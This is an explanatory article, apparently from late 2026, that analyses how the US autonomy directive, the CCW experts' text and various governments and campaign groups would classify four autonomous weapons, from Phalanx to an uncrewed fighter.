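An interceptor drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if a pilot marks the target. If it picks its own targets above a base while an operator watches, it is autonomous but still exempt from review. The exemption is doubtful over an ordinary city, which is not obviously an installation or a platform. It never applies if nobody can stop the drone.

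**A torpedo-releasing mine** falls outside the directive, which excludes mines. The exclusion is odd for a weapon like CAPTOR, which left the choice of submarine to software. The navy that lays the weapon calls the whole thing a mine, though the Pentagon might argue that the released torpedo is a guided munition and therefore covered. The law of armed conflict applies whether or not the directive does.

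An uncrewed fighter is semi-autonomous if its operator picks a particular enemy aircraft or flight. If it also has a mode for attacking any fighter in an area, it needs both senior reviews, even if nobody plans to use that mode often. Just Security points out that the distinction can become unclear during a mission, for example when a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives. A flight of four fighters could split up in the same way, and the directive does not specify whether the uncrewed fighter may then hunt them one by one.

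Unlike the exemption for crewed ships and bases, the third exemption does not require an urgent or saturation attack. Read literally, it would let the Pentagon skip the senior review before fielding a supervised uncrewed fighter that could shoot down a crewed jet to protect itself. The US Air Force's promise that a human operator will decide every weapon release is stricter, but it would be easier to change than a law.

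### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in September, but no revision appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

The order was to "responsibly accelerate" the military's use of AI, which could mean faster reviews, wider exemptions or only new definitions. New definitions would be useful. Just Security has asked the Pentagon to explain how it would classify both the scattered formation and AI systems that plan an attack without firing anything. For a defensive weapon, the most valuable change might be a sentence stating whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

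Because the directive is only a department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. Provisions in the Senate's annual defence bill could put limits on autonomous weapons into law, but none appears to have been enacted by early December.

### The UN experts' text

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular arms, such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of government experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. These non-binding elements are the closest thing to an internationally agreed description of an autonomous weapon.

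In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the central sentence of paragraph 25, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. The system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without help from its operator, and the attack must result in "loss of life".

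According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said shortly before the adoption that members understood the paragraph to depend on what a system is capable of doing, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A government therefore cannot exclude Phalanx from the description just by calling it defensive.

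The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. Specifying only a category of targets and letting the system choose among them is not enough to exclude a weapon. This distinction closely matches the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

It is less clear how far the words about loss of life narrow the description. The opening sentence of an earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred only to engaging a target. Under the final wording, a government could argue that Iron Dome is outside the description because it destroys rockets with nobody aboard. Another could reply that an interceptor or its debris can kill, and the chair said that one part of the paragraph is based on a system's effects. Phalanx is easier to classify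 because it can engage crewed aircraft and boats. If the description depends on capability, it covers Phalanx even when the system fires only at missiles.

Sari sees a different problem with capability. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the equipment that finds a target may change from one engagement to the next. A literal reading of paragraph 25 could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might supply data to one. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to give the sensor the legal review that the treaty requires for new weapons. The chair thought the new wording meant much the same as earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated, but Sari doubts this. The dispute would matter a great deal for a project like Golden Dome, which is meant to connect satellites, radars and interceptors in changing combinations.

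A weapon that meets the description is not thereby banned. The consequences come from other paragraphs. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes them as they stood in the July draft. The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, promotes respect for the law of armed conflict. The draft:

- prohibited using a system when its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires (paragraph 32);
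- required human judgement and control, with four specific measures for putting them into practice (paragraph 36);
- required testing in realistic and varied conditions, and functions that are adequately predictable and reliable (paragraphs 38 and 39).

Løvold, who favours a treaty, says in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that American and Russian edits weakened the adopted version. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

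Governments already read the control paragraph differently. Turkey told the meeting that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read paragraph 36(d), one of the four measures, as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. The ICRC, by contrast, valued the four measures as practical guidance that the final text had to keep.

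Turkey's reading is reasonable for a ship defending itself against a missile. It is harder to accept for an uncrewed fighter such as Turkey's own Kızılelma, if "self-protection" means killing a pilot to save a machine. International humanitarian law probably would not forbid that, because its proportionality rule covers harm to civilians, not to enemy pilots who are still fighting, so a stricter limit would require a new rule.

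### Two more years of drafting

The CCW's 128 member states could have decided in November to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' text. There was plenty of support, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the weapons on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days of negotiations spread over 2027 and 2028. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft protocol by the end of 2027.

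But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block what the others want. On the final night of the review conference in Geneva, at about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone, according to Løvold.

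The result is a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news site JURIST. The Swiss hosts called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, and JURIST to both Russia and the United States. Both accounts may be fair, since Russia objected to particular words on the last night and the United States had argued for voluntary norms throughout.

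The rules for a crew at sea did not change. A binding rule can now come no earlier than 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

### Positions on the four weapons

Most governments and campaigners in these talks argue about autonomous weapons in general, and few have published a detailed view on close-in guns or torpedo mines. Their positions on the four cases must therefore be inferred from broader statements.

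**The United States and Russia** both oppose new binding rules and consider existing law sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Under their position, all four weapons would be allowed internationally as long as their users obey international humanitarian law. The United States also has its own domestic directive. In earlier working papers, Russia proposed a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, limited to uncrewed equipment "other than ordnance" that is meant to work without any operator involvement. An exploding interceptor drone and a torpedo mine could both count as ordnance under that definition, which would leave the uncrewed fighter as the main weapon covered.

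**Turkey** joined the consensus on the experts' text but does not want it to lead to a treaty. Turkey would permit autonomous action within limits a person has set beforehand. A torpedo mine could meet that condition as easily as Phalanx, since a person chooses where to lay it and which sounds should trigger it.

In a 2022 working paper, **China** called for a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and listed five features of them, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Phalanx has none of these three features. A torpedo mine may be impossible to stop, but it does not learn, and a well-designed one does not attack everything that passes. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons that exist today and none of the four cases discussed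 here.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are "military objectives by nature". Its working paper names missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that a warship will still be a military object when the weapon strikes, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. Negotiators had included the "by nature" restriction in the December 2025 draft, but it was gone by July.

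The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents a person. A fighter's radar profile represents an aircraft, so the wording would seem to allow an automatic attack on a crewed fighter or submarine if the weapon also met the requirements on control and predictable effects. The proposal might not allow automatic fire at a hobby drone carrying a grenade, because such a drone is civilian by nature and military only by use. A Shahed would be a lawful target under the same rule. Defenders facing thousands of adapted commercial drones would probably ask for an exception.

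The torpedo mine would have more trouble meeting the ICRC's other conditions. Since 2021 the organisation has also recommended limiting how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and supervising it so that people can step in. A mine that disables itself after a week in closed waters could meet the time and area limits, but a navy could not easily supervise a mine that its radios cannot reach.

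**Stop Killer Robots**, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants binding law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that the draft's practical requirements, such as weapons reviews, should become the basis for legal rules. The coalition has long sought bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Both bans could still allow Phalanx to fire at missiles, though the campaign would regulate it. They would probably not allow a mine that nobody can contact. The uncrewed fighter is harder to classify because it depends on whether the target is considered to be the aircraft or the pilot.

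In the table, "limit" means the weapon could be used only under conditions beyond those in the general law of armed conflict. The first column assumes automatic fire at missiles, and the other columns assume software chooses the individual target. The entries are inferences from the positions above, not official rulings.

| Position | Phalanx | Interceptor drone | Torpedo mine, against submarines | Uncrewed fighter, against crewed jets |
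|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Permit, exempt from senior review | Permit if supervised and defending a base; otherwise limit | Not covered | Limit, two senior reviews; possibly exempt in self-defence |
| US and Russia in Geneva | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Turkey | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit within preset limits |
| China, 2022 | Permit | Permit | Probably permit | Permit if someone can stop it |
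| UN experts' text, if it became law | Limit | Limit, if it can kill people | Limit | Limit |
| ICRC | Limit | Limit; adapted civilian drones doubtful | Limit, and may fail on supervision | Limit |
| Stop Killer Robots | Limit | Limit | Probably forbid | Forbid or limit, depending on who counts as the target |

None of these positions would clearly forbid Phalanx from shooting at missiles. A government that opposes a treaty on the grounds that it needs missile defence is therefore objecting to a ban that the main supporters of a treaty have not proposed. Its stronger objection is that a rule on testing or supervision that suits an uncrewed fighter might force a navy to redesign a gun that has six seconds to act.

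The number of governments that want binding rules is also uncertain, because the published counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. In November the campaign counted 98, including states that were open to negotiating a binding instrument but had not said they supported one. A state can also support a treaty in principle while disagreeing about how it should treat a crewed submarine.

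Supporters could negotiate among themselves outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. They could then write a clear rule that software may select missiles and drones as targets, but not crewed aircraft or submarines. However, the states that build most of the relevant weapons might not join. Within the CCW, those states can help draft the text, but any one of them can block such a rule.
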